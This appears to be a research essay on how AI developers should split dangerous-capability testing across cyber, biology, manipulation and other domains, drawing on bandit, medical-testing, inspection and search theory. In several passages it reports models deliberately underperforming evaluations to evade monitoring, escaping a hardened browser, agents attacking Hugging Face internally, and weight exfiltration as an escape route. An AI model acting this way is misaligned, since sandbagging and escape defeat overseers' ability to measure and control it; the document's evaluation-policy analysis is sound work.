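The 1/gap² rule becomes impractical when the gap is almost zero. If the cyber gap in the example were 0.01, the company would need about 15,000 expert-days to reduce its chance of a mistake there to 0.7%. Locatelli and colleagues deal with this by letting the player ignore mistakes within a narrow band around the pass mark. A developer can do something similar by treating a model in that band as if it had crossed the threshold. This precautionary classification can replace much of the testing.

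Doctors make the same choice when they treat a patient without waiting for a diagnosis. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the standard model, which dates from 1980. In this model, a test is useful only when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing.

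In *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017) estimated when a tuberculosis test is worth doing in Uganda. Their patients had HIV, symptoms of tuberculosis and a negative result from an older test. About 17% of them had the disease, and treatment seemed worthwhile above a probability of about 12%. The newer Xpert test detects only 61% of cases in this group, but it rarely gives a false positive. It is worth doing because a negative result lowers a patient's probability from 17% to about 7%, and the doctor would then withhold treatment. Decroo and colleagues estimate that above 28% the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would no longer bring the probability below 12%. For example, a negative result would lower a patient's probability from 40% to only about 21%.

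The upper cut-off depends on how well the test can rule the disease out. If a test misses many cases, a negative result isn't very reassuring, so the doctor should start treating without testing at a lower probability of disease. Similarly, if AI evaluations often miss abilities that a determined user could bring out, the developer has more reason to apply safeguards early.

OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, after finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical. But OpenAI was already isolating test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection of its weights, the files that would let a thief run it. It had also begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent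 and was pausing internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. These steps left OpenAI with less to change by the time it reached a firm verdict.

Further testing still had some value. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the preliminary finding led OpenAI to expand its safety testing. A clear negative result could have let the company lift expensive restrictions. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI would have had some of this expense even without Astra, because it was also responding to the Hugging Face incident. But a company should be willing to spend more on testing whether it needs a precaution when that precaution is expensive.

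A test can also inform a different decision. Decroo and colleagues note that a doctor who has already decided to treat may still order an Xpert test, because it detects resistance to a major tuberculosis drug and so affects the choice of treatment. OpenAI had to decide who should have access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. It describes expert-led assessments in which Astra escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. Results this specific can help a company decide which uses to restrict, even if the safeguards are already in place.

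Precautionary classification also shifts expert work from assessing the model's abilities to testing its safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that capability evaluations show whether safeguards are necessary, and red-teaming shows whether they are sufficient. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around Astra's restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone still had to find out what happened with the other 8.5%, and whether further layers of protection would catch them. A developer that uses precautionary classification to skip a deep capability assessment may therefore save less expert time than it expects.

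Treating a model as dangerous can also replace testing only where suitable safeguards exist. If a model reaches Critical ability in any tracked category, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cyber, OpenAI could draw on familiar security measures such as isolation and monitoring. In a domain without such measures, treating the model as dangerous could mean stopping work on it, which would be much more disruptive than a deep assessment. OpenAI's public framework has no risk tiers for manipulation, so it isn't clear what a precautionary classification would require there.

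### Harms of different sizes

The bandit calculation counts every mistake equally, but missing a model's ability to help start a pandemic would be much worse than missing its ability to automate ordinary fraud. Missing a danger is also usually worse than raising a false alarm.

The best reply is to weight mistakes by the harm they cause. Suppose a mistake in biology is ten times as harmful as one in any other domain, and AI research and manipulation get 10 days each. The best split of the remaining 180 days then shifts from about 132 for cyber and 48 for biology to about 112 and 68, so biology gains only 20 days. If mistakes were instead weighted equally and biology's gap were halved to 0.1, biology would be as hard to judge as cyber and would get 90 days. The gap matters more because the chance of a mistake falls very quickly with more days of testing, so a moderate number of extra days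 offsets the greater harm.

OpenAI already prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because of the severity of the potential harm. A developer can also account for severity when setting the threshold, as doctors do when they treat a dangerous or contagious disease at a lower probability that the patient has it. If missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, the developer can set the alert level well below the point of real danger.

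Someone still has to choose the weights, and experts could reasonably disagree by more than a factor of ten about how a pandemic compares with a long power cut. The example suggests that such disagreements should change the split less than disagreements about the gap, so weighting is a workable fix if the estimates of the gap are sound.

### Experts who cannot switch domains

The example also assumes that a day saved on manipulation testing can be spent on cyber testing, although most specialists can work in only one domain. If a company employs fixed teams, leaving the manipulation team idle doesn't add any cyber testing.

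Over a longer period, the company can change whom it hires and which outside testers it pays. Computing power, software engineers and time with an unreleased model are also easier to move between domains than specialists are. The argument for concentration is therefore strongest for annual budgets and shared resources and weaker for the two weeks before a release, when the company has to work with the specialists it already has.

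### Gaps that nobody has measured

In threshold-driven testing, a developer has to know the gap to decide where to test, but it learns the gap by testing. Suppose the company in the example is wrong about manipulation, and its model is 0.1 below the threshold instead of 0.8. If it tests for the 2.4 days that the 1/gap² split allows, there is an 18% chance that it will still estimate a gap of more than 0.4, and manipulation will keep looking safe. With 10 days of testing, that chance falls to 3%.

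A company that doesn't know the gaps in advance can work in stages, as the bandit algorithms do. It first has to take a rough measurement in every domain. It then spends more days on the domains that look close to their thresholds, and adjusts the split as its estimates improve. If it starts with 10 days in each domain and its estimates are accurate, Locatelli and colleagues' rule assigns the next 30 days to cyber. After that, the rule assigns four days to cyber for every day in biology, ending with the 144 and 36 days in the table. If the first measurement in manipulation were unexpectedly close to the threshold, the company would move days there.

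This reply works for random error, which shrinks as testers do more work, but not for tests that consistently understate what a model can do. Suppose a model is 0.1 above a threshold and every test understates its ability by 0.15. After 10 days of testing, the company has a 62% chance of wrongly placing the model below the threshold. After 150 days, the chance is 89%, and the company is more confident in the wrong answer.

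Testers have good reason to worry about underestimating a model's abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work that improved performance on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, with techniques such as letting the model use tools and reason step by step. A model may also hide its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra does this in ordinary use.

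The best remedy is to use some of the expert time for better methods instead of more repetitions. Where a developer suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome this, or for a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. Both make the measured gap smaller and more believable. They are as necessary in a first light test as in a deep assessment, because if the light test badly understates the model's ability in a domain, that domain may never get a deep assessment.

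### Gaps that move

In the bandit problem, each slot machine's average payout stays the same throughout the game, but AI capabilities change from one model to the next. If the next model were 0.1 better in every domain, cyber would reach its threshold, and biology would be as close to its own threshold as cyber had been. Splitting the testing days by the old gaps would give biology about a quarter of the days it needed to match cyber's earlier precision.

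Developers respond by widening "near" to include any threshold that a model might cross before the next assessment. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers currently express this safety buffer as an amount of effective compute or a number of months. They then choose evaluation results that would show a model is that far from the threshold, so that they have enough time to prepare safeguards. Google also says that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches the relevant level, where appropriate, which makes a late warning less harmful.

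A buffer works well when progress is fairly steady and the developer explains how it chose the buffer's size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one company for planning its evaluations around a "safety buffer" without explaining what the buffer is or what determines how often it tests. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a domain counts as distant because the model is years from the threshold or because the company chose a narrow buffer.

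The size of the buffer also depends on how fast the company expects models to improve in that domain. If manipulation ability has been rising by 0.05 with each model, a gap of 0.8 would take sixteen models to close at that rate. But a single jump of 0.7 would shrink the gap to 0.1, and if the company tests only near thresholds, it might have no test scheduled that would detect the change.

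## Why keep checking domains that look far from a threshold?

If a model crosses a threshold in a domain that nobody is testing, the developer doesn't add safeguards, and any harm continues until someone notices. Minimum coverage limits how long that can take. Research in other fields gives conflicting guidance on whether this protection is worthwhile where a crossing looks unlikely. Research on equipment inspection suggests that even unlikely failures deserve occasional checks, while research on searching for lost objects suggests ignoring the least likely places. The conclusions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens after a miss.

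### How often to check when harm accumulates

Some equipment can fail without anyone noticing. A backup generator can be broken for months before a test or a power cut reveals the fault, so its owner has to decide how often to test it. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the classic treatment of this problem in 1963. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, set out its assumptions: only an inspection can reveal the failure, every inspection is perfect and instantaneous, and inspections continue until one finds the failure.

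Suppose that a developer runs n evenly spaced checks a year in one risk domain, at a cost of c each. Crossings occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each one does harm worth L a year until a check finds it. A crossing falls, on average, halfway between two checks, so the mean detection delay is 1/(2n) years. The expected yearly cost is therefore:

cn + λL/(2n)

More checks increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at n = √(λL/2c).

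If a year of undetected harm costs as much as 100 checks and λ is 0.5, or one crossing every two years, the developer should check five times a year. If λ is 0.02, or one crossing every fifty years, it should check once a year. The crossing rate is 25 times lower, but the domain still gets a fifth as many checks because the first few checks reduce the delay most. Going from one check a year to two cuts the average delay by three months, while going from five to six cuts it by only about six days.

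The square root also limits the damage from a bad estimate of λ, which matters because nobody knows the true crossing rates. If a developer's estimate of λ is four times too high or too low, it runs twice or half as many checks as it should, and its total cost is 25% above the minimum. A developer that thinks λ is 0.02 when it is really 0.5 will pay an expected 26c a year instead of 10c. But if it stopped checking altogether, it would lose an expected 50c a year for every year that a crossing lasted. When the probability of failure isn't known at all, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax solution, which keeps the worst-case expected cost as low as possible.

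The calculation so far treats harm as constant from the day of the crossing, but harm may grow as criminals learn what a model can do and share their methods. Invasive species cause a similar problem. *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* points out that less surveillance may let a population grow and spread before anyone finds it, which increases the damage and the cost of control. If the harm from a crossing starts at zero and grows steadily, the best number of checks is proportional to the cube root of the crossing rate, λ. A domain with a crossing rate 25 times lower then gets about a third as many checks, rather than the fifth it would get if harm were constant.

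The crossing rate can also change. A crossing is unlikely right after a thorough assessment finds a large gap, but it becomes more likely as models improve. Kaio and Osaki calculate an inspection schedule for equipment that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. With an average lifetime of 200 time units, the first inspection is best done after about 123 units. The next comes 77 units later, and by the sixth inspection the interval is down to 64. They also show that a simple approximation, which applies the square-root rule to the current failure rate, costs less than 0.5% more than the exact schedule. A large gap is therefore a good reason to delay the next check but, under these assumptions, not to cancel it.

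### When to leave a place unsearched

Search theory began in the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and other analysts for the US Navy studied how to find submarines. Koopman (1957) later published his approach to dividing a fixed amount of effort among places where a target might be. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) works through an example with two areas of the same size, where the target has a 90% chance of being in one and a 10% chance of being in the other. The searchers should start in the likelier area and enter the other only after they have swept 2.2 times the area of the first. Their path is partly random and overlaps itself, so this much searching gives them an 89% chance of finding a target that is there. If they run out of fuel sooner, they should never visit the second area.

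Hauser and McCarthy (2009), in *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, apply similar reasoning to invasive species, which may infest several sites or none. This is closer to AI testing, because a model can cross several thresholds or none. The best amount of search effort at each site depends on how likely the species is to be there, how easy it is to find and how much finding it would help.

A single release decision works the same way. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and L the total loss if the developer releases it without noticing the crossing. Let s be the test's detection rate, roughly the chance that a day of testing detects a crossing if there is one. The first day of testing is then worth about psL.

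Suppose that s is 0.5 and L is worth 50 expert-days. The developer shouldn't test if p is 0.02, because the first day is worth only 0.5 expert-days, less than the day it takes, but should test if p is 0.2, because the first day is then worth five. *Resource allocation for efficient environmental management*, by Hauser, McCarthy and colleagues, gives a formula for when to stop that accounts for each extra day being worth less than the last. In this example, it gives about 3.2 days when p is 0.2 and none when p is 0.04 or less.

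But 50 expert-days is a very small loss compared with the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If L were 50,000 expert-days, the first day of testing would be worthwhile whenever p was above 1 in 25,000. Few domains on a developer's list would fall below that.

A supporter of threshold-driven testing can reply that experts are scarce, so a day of testing should be worth more than what the same expert could achieve elsewhere. Even when the potential harm is very large in every domain, a day spent on an unlikely crossing may be badly spent. This is true for a small budget, but with a larger one, each extra day spent on the domain where a crossing is more likely soon yields less. If two domains have the same L and an s of 0.5, and their values of p are 0.2 and 0.02, the developer should spend the first 4.6 days on the more likely domain and then divide its time equally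 between the two. If the tests are ten times slower at finding crossings, the more likely domain gets the first 46 days. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) describes the same pattern at sea, where the best search begins around the most likely point and spreads outward as more effort becomes available, while still going back over the centre.

Richardson also describes "whereabouts" searches, in which the searcher succeeds either by finding the target or by guessing correctly where it is. In many such searches, it is best to skip the most likely place, search the others, and guess the most likely place if they are empty. Similarly, a developer that has already decided to treat its model as dangerous in cyber may achieve less by spending another day confirming that decision than by spending it on biology or manipulation. The comparison is imperfect because a submarine can be in only one place,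 while a model can be dangerous in several domains, and because cyber tests may still help the developer choose its safeguards.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the numbers is a reason to spread resources more widely, but this doesn't follow from average losses alone. If a developer thinks p is equally likely to be zero or 0.04, its average estimate is 0.02, and a day of testing has the same expected value as if the developer were certain that p was 0.02. Spreading effort makes more sense for a developer that particularly wants to avoid its worst outcomes, or that might learn enough from a first test to change its later plans.

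### How long an undetected crossing lasts

The inspection calculation assumes that harm continues until a check finds the crossing. But harm could also stop because the developer retires the model, victims complain, or an outside researcher finds the problem.

If harm stops by itself after H years, a crossing that nobody checks for causes a total loss of LH. The expected yearly cost is √(2cλL) with the best number of checks and λLH with none. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if λ is greater than 2c/(LH²), which gives the inspection calculation a cut-off too.

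The table shows expected costs for the crossings that begin in one year. One unit is the cost of one check, and a year of undetected harm counts as 100 units.

| Crossings a year | Best number of checks | Cost with checks | No checks, harm lasts 3 months | No checks, harm lasts 1 year | No checks, harm lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 50 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 30 |
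| 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With one threshold crossing every fifty years, the developer breaks even on checks if the harm would last a year without them. If the harm would last three months, the total expected cost is four times as high with checks as without. If it would last three years, checks cut the expected cost by two thirds.

The case for checking a remote domain therefore depends heavily on how quickly people would notice a crossing without a test. Because H is squared in the cut-off, halving H means λ must be four times higher to justify checks. Someone who wants to skip tests in a domain has to show that a crossing is unlikely and that either people would notice it soon or it would do little harm.

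*Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* considers equipment that shows symptoms only some time after it fails, so that either an inspection or the symptoms can reveal the fault. In AI, that delay probably varies a lot between domains. Victims of a large fraud campaign may report it within days, but a small group using a model to develop a pathogen would try to hide its work until the attack.

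### Open weights, hosted access and internal use

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them. If a check six months later finds that the model has crossed a threshold, the developer can still warn potential victims and hold back its next model. The release is therefore close to the single decision in the search calculation, and nearly all of the benefit of testing comes from tests done before it.

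In the search calculation, the best plan was no testing when p was 0.02 and L was 50 expert-days. But for an open-weight release, L has to include all the harm that people might do with copies of the model. If that harm is equivalent to 100 expert-days a year and the model remains useful for three years, L is 300. The first day of testing is then worth three expert-days, and the best plan is a little over two days of testing. p also has to include the chance that the model crosses the threshold later, when users retrain it or give it better tools. Both corrections favour testing unlikely domains before release.

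With hosted access, people use the model through the developer's servers. If the developer finds that the model has crossed a danger threshold, it can block certain requests, limit access or withdraw the model. These steps can't undo help the model has already given, but they can stop it from giving more. Regular checks make more sense with hosted access because finding the problem lets the developer end much of the harm.

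The developer can also watch how customers use a hosted model, which may shorten H. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that monitoring addresses many manipulation risks better than pre-release tests. If monitoring reliably exposed a dangerous rise in persuasive ability within three months, and such a rise happened about once in fifty years, skipping the tests would be the better choice according to the table. But OpenAI would need evidence that monitoring is that fast. Monitoring might miss thousands of private conversations that each shift someone's opinion slightly, even if it could catch a coordinated network of false accounts.

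Outsiders can also test a hosted model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, note that many people can examine a model after release without the pressure of a launch date. They doubt this will quickly correct estimates of danger, because resources may not go to the most informative tests and teams also have to prepare for the next model. They expect quick revisions mainly after a surprising, concrete hazard, when harm may already have begun.

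Many crossings happen when a developer updates a model, not at random times, which complicates the inspection calculation. A test just before the update can catch such a crossing without delay. But a developer that updates its model every month would then run twelve tests a year in a domain where the square-root rule gives one. In a domain where a crossing is unlikely, only a very cheap test is worth running before every update, though a more expensive one might make sense before every twelfth.

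A model can cause harm through internal use before any release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The developer can usually stop the work once it knows about a problem, so regular checks suit harms that build up gradually, such as a model repeatedly inserting flaws into the company's code. Regular checks are much less useful against a model that copies its own weights to an outside server, because a single success could be impossible to reverse. The developer has to test for that before giving the model the access it would need to escape. Few outsiders can see internal use, so without the developer's own tests and monitoring, a model could cross a threshold long before anyone noticed.

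### When tests miss a crossing

The calculations for regular checks have so far assumed that a check always finds a crossing. Suppose that each check finds it with probability q. On average, the first check comes half an interval after the crossing, and the developer needs 1/q checks to find it. The mean detection delay is therefore:

(1/q − 1/2)/n

For a perfect check, q is 1 and the delay is half an interval. If q is 0.25, the delay is 3.5 intervals, seven times longer. With annual checks, the delay is three and a half years instead of six months. Kaio and Osaki's schedule for imperfect inspections includes the same factor. The best response to a weak test is to run it more often, but even on the best schedule, a test with a q of 0.25 costs about 2.6 times as much overall as a perfect test with the same price.

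A weak test can still be a good choice if it is cheap. Suppose a perfect check costs one unit, and a light test with a 0.25 chance (q) of detecting a crossing costs a seventh of a unit. Seven light tests a year would cost as much as one perfect check a year and give the same average delay of six months. If the light test cost any less, it would be the better choice. Automated tests cost far less than an uplift trial, so a light test could be a sensible way to watch a domain that is unlikely to cross its threshold, even if each test would miss most crossings.

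Repeated testing works only if each repetition has a new chance of detecting that a model has crossed the threshold. A test that consistently understates what a model can do may miss the same crossing every time, so the developer would do better to vary the questions, tools and testers than to repeat the same test.

Passing a test is also less reassuring when the test is unreliable. Kaio and Osaki consider inspections that can miss failures and raise false alarms, for equipment with a constant failure rate. The best schedule has a long wait before the first inspection and shorter, equal intervals afterwards. New equipment is known to work at the start, but after it passes an imperfect inspection, there is some chance that it has already failed. Similarly, a developer that has only a low score on a light test should check again sooner than one with a convincing deep assessment.

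False alarms can remove most of the savings from cheap tests. Suppose the light test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and each alarm leads to an expert assessment costing ten units. The false alarms then add an average of half a unit to every test, more than three times the price of the test. Seven tests a year would cost 4.5 units instead of one unit. A developer could reduce false alarms by raising the score that triggers an alarm, but would then miss more real crossings.

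A poor enough test may not be worth running. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* develops a rule for deciding this from the costs and the chance that an inspection detects an existing failure. Tests for manipulation are still at an early stage, so a developer might gain more by spending a year's testing budget on building a better test than on running the current ones.

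### Tests beyond the threshold

Bova and colleagues model what happens when tests become less sensitive as AI models become more dangerous. They place all danger on a single scale, with each test aimed at a particular level. A test can miss danger, but it never detects more than the AI model poses. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects.

In the simplest simulation, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models become one level more dangerous with each step of progress. Weaker testing has a quarter of the detection rate of strong testing. When each detection rate is the same at every danger level, strong testing finds the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps and weaker testing after 1.5. Weaker testing misses the crossing completely a little under 10% of the time, even when models reach the top of the scale. More tests apply to models as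 they become more dangerous, so the next test may catch a crossing that the previous one missed.

Bova and colleagues then make testing less frequent from level 6, just past the threshold. With weaker testing, the chance of missing the crossing rises from about 10% to 40%. With strong testing, it reaches only about 10%, because the tests between levels 5 and 6 already catch most crossings. The average delay with weaker testing falls slightly, from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because it includes just the crossings that the tests find, and they now miss many that would have taken longest to find.

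If developers set the danger threshold beyond the point where testing thins out, they have more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing, even if testing at lower levels is strong. If they instead put most of the testing above level 6, the delay grows by about one step, and evaluators badly underestimate the danger until models reach the well-tested levels. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend balancing tests near the estimated frontier with tests for more severe danger.

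Bova and colleagues warn against waiting too long to build tests. A late start means spending more money in a shorter period to reach the same detection rate, and it leaves evaluators with less information about where to aim the tests. This is a further reason to keep some testing going in a domain that looks far from a threshold. A company that lets its biology tests lapse, for example, may need months to rebuild them when biology becomes urgent. They don't estimate the effect of such a delay.

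The percentages in these simulations are illustrations, since the detection rates were assumed and the paper describes the rates of real evaluations as difficult to infer. The simulations also have only one scale of danger, whereas a developer has to divide its effort among several domains. They therefore support testing at a range of difficulties within a domain more directly than testing every domain. A domain with no tests has a detection rate of zero, so the formula gives a 100% chance of missing a threshold crossing there, but this doesn't show how much testing the domain deserves.

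Bova and colleagues expect the greatest risks to come from AI agents that combine dangerous abilities, such as long-term planning, deception and collusion with other agents. They therefore consider it important to understand how several measures of danger relate to each other, but they leave that question open. If they are right about combined abilities, a domain can matter before a model reaches its threshold, because a moderate ability there could make a stronger ability elsewhere much more dangerous.

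## What do regular readings in every domain reveal about trends?

Tests that find no danger are still useful. If a developer gives each new model the same test, the scores show how fast models are approaching a threshold, and so roughly how much time remains to prepare safeguards. Under threshold-driven testing, the developer starts collecting these scores only when a model already looks close to the threshold, so it has very little data on the rate of progress when it needs it.

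The EU's Code of Practice requires providers to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest capability tier that any of their models has reached. This applies to risks with capability tiers, which include the four that every provider must assess. Providers may give a range of dates and draw on outside forecasts, but they have to justify the estimate. A provider with no earlier scores in a domain could hardly do so without someone else's data.

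### How long a series has to be

Suppose that a developer tests at times t, measured in years, and that ability rises in a straight line. Each score has a random error with a typical size of σ. The standard error of the estimated slope, which is the yearly rate of progress, is then:

σ/√Σ(t − mean t)²

The sum adds the squared distance of each test date from the average date, so widely spaced tests count for more than tests close together. For eight quarterly readings, the sum is 2.625 and the standard error is about 0.62σ a year. For two readings a quarter apart, the sum is 0.031 and the standard error is about 5.7σ a year, about nine times as large.

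The next table applies this to an invented domain with a gap of 0.4, a true rate of progress of 0.2 a year and a σ of 0.05, so the model will reach the threshold in two years. The last column gives the 95% range for the time left that a developer who knew the gap exactly would typically calculate.

| Readings | Period covered | Standard error of the slope, per year | Estimated time left |
|---|---|---|---|
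| 2 | 3 months | 5.7σ | 6 months to never |
| 3 | 6 months | 2.8σ | 10 months to never |
| 4 | 9 months | 1.8σ | 1.1 to 16 years |
| 8 | 21 months | 0.62σ | 1.5 to 2.9 years |
| 2 | 21 months | 0.81σ | 1.4 to 3.3 years |

A developer that starts testing when the gap is already 0.4 has to wait most of a year before it can even rule out that progress has stopped. By then it has used more than a third of its two years.

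The last row shows that two readings 21 months apart are nearly as informative as eight over the same period. Most of the benefit comes from having one early reading, so minimum coverage can involve little testing. But two readings can't show whether progress sped up between them, and a single faulty score would spoil the estimate.

A series that begins with an alarming score also tends to underestimate the trend. Scores that set off an alarm are more likely than others to be too high by chance, so the next score tends to fall back. If the model's true ability is exactly at the alert level, a score that sets off the alarm is too high by an average of 0.8σ. In the example, an error of that size would lower the rate estimated at the next quarter's reading from 0.2 a year to 0.04. The developer could avoid this error by testing the same model again and starting the series from the second score.

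In one respect, a trend is easier to measure than the gap between a model's ability and a danger threshold. A test that always understates ability by 0.15 gives the wrong gap but the right trend, because the error cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from another. The error doesn't fully cancel out if the test understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones.

### Filling in the past

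A supporter of threshold-driven testing can reply that a developer doesn't need to start early. When a domain begins to look dangerous, the developer can run the test on its old models too and get two years of readings in a few weeks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has done something like this. It began testing in November 2023, but the trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, go back to models released in 2022. For some older models, the institute tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date, which it warns may make progress look slower than it was.

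Testing old models later to fill in the trend works well if the tests are automated and the developer has kept the models. It is much less practical for an uplift trial or a persuasion experiment, which would need new volunteers for every old model. It also can't begin until someone realises that the domain deserves attention, and without a first test they may not realise this. The reply therefore weakens the case for frequent readings in domains far from a danger threshold more than the case for occasional ones.

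### Who repeats the same tests

The institute's report combines results from more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute's methods range from automatically graded questions to simulated computer networks and trials with human participants, though it doesn't use every method in every domain. It usually runs each task ten times per model. The report gives the best performance so far in each domain without naming the models.

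| Domain and test | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: tasks for someone early in their career | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Autonomy: software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Loss of control: simplified steps in self-replication | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Biology: open-ended questions | 40% below experts with PhDs, 2022 | 60% above them, 2025 |

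Ability rose steeply in all four rows, but the rows have no common unit, so readers can't tell from them whether ability is rising faster in biology than in cyber, or which domain is closer to causing harm. Both comparisons require a threshold on each test's own scale.

The institute also studies persuasion. It found that larger models are more persuasive, but special training after the main run raises persuasiveness more than size does. It plans regular editions of the report and has published its 2026 cyber results separately.

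In China, the safety organisation Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform in 2025 that follows models from 15 developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced the platform's first quarterly report, argues that developers' own assessments aren't standardised and that one-off outside evaluations don't track changes over time. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a second version of the platform was released in July 2026, as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

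Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, assesses a wider set of seven areas, including strategic deception, collusion between AI systems, and AI research that runs without human control. It uses a "yellow line" as an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a "red line" to mark a risk so high that development or release should stop. Repeated readings are especially useful with two lines because they can show how long models take to get from the first to the second, which is the time available to prepare.

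The newest programme, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI safety company Gray Swan, went online in late 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan sorts the results into nine risk areas and calls four of them catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has tested 54 models on how well their safeguards resist requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and 20 on reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task.

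The tracker's coverage is uneven. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra contains 16 results, while its report on GPT-6.2 Sol, published the same day, contains nine. The tests of chemical and biological misuse measure how easily attackers can get past a model's safeguards, not how much the model could help them afterward, so a developer can't use them to estimate how close the model is to a capability threshold. They could still show that safeguards are getting weaker, which repeated capability tests would not detect.

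A public series of readings can partly replace a developer's own. A developer that releases two models a year would need several years to collect eight readings, but an institute that tests every developer's models can collect them much sooner. The developer could then take the rate of progress from the public series and test its own model once to see where it falls on the trend. This is a good way to meet the Code's requirement for dates, as long as the developer's models improve at about the same rate as other developers' models.

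### Cyber doubling times

The AI Security Institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in its main set of cyber tests, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, which it calls the model's time horizon.

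The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In May 2026, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. It couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

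These differences matter a great deal for planning, because a time horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 2.8 times in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. Reaching eight hours from there would take more than three years on the slower trend and almost two on the faster one. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best cyber model of its time, so the jump at the frontier was perhaps smaller than this comparison suggests.

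Part of the change from 8 months to 4.7 may come from the choice of dates. The earlier trend went back to 2023, while the later one began in late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason step by step. When the institute left out any single model, the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's tests on software tasks also support the faster rate. The institute calculates from them a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

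The series gave officials a reason to act before anyone could show that a threshold was close. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his comments to the institute's research, including the cyber doubling times. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20. How much the series contributed is hard to know, because a major cyberattack had recently hit a government department and Burnham had just spoken to the heads of two AI companies.

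Repeated tests also show how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that an open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A government that knows this gap can estimate when criminals will be able to run something like today's best restricted model on their own computers.

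But the series didn't predict the acceleration. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes progress as "much faster than anyone expected", although the institute had been testing models for three years. A fitted trend assumes progress will continue at its past rate, and the institute warned in December 2025 against reading its report as a forecast.

Regular readings take time to confirm that progress has sped up. Suppose the rate in the earlier example doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 a year after eight quarterly readings. If the developer fits a new line to the readings from that point on, it needs nine months to a year to be reasonably sure of the change. At the new rate, a model closes the whole 0.4 gap in a year. Regular readings are therefore useful for setting a budget or a hiring plan, but a developer shouldn't rely on them to warn of a sudden jump.

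The institute also says its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how models will perform against real, defended systems. Its two simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access. A new version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. The version tested earlier had not completed both, so a developer that tests only when it launches a new model could miss large gains between launches.

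### Could one general score replace the domain tests?

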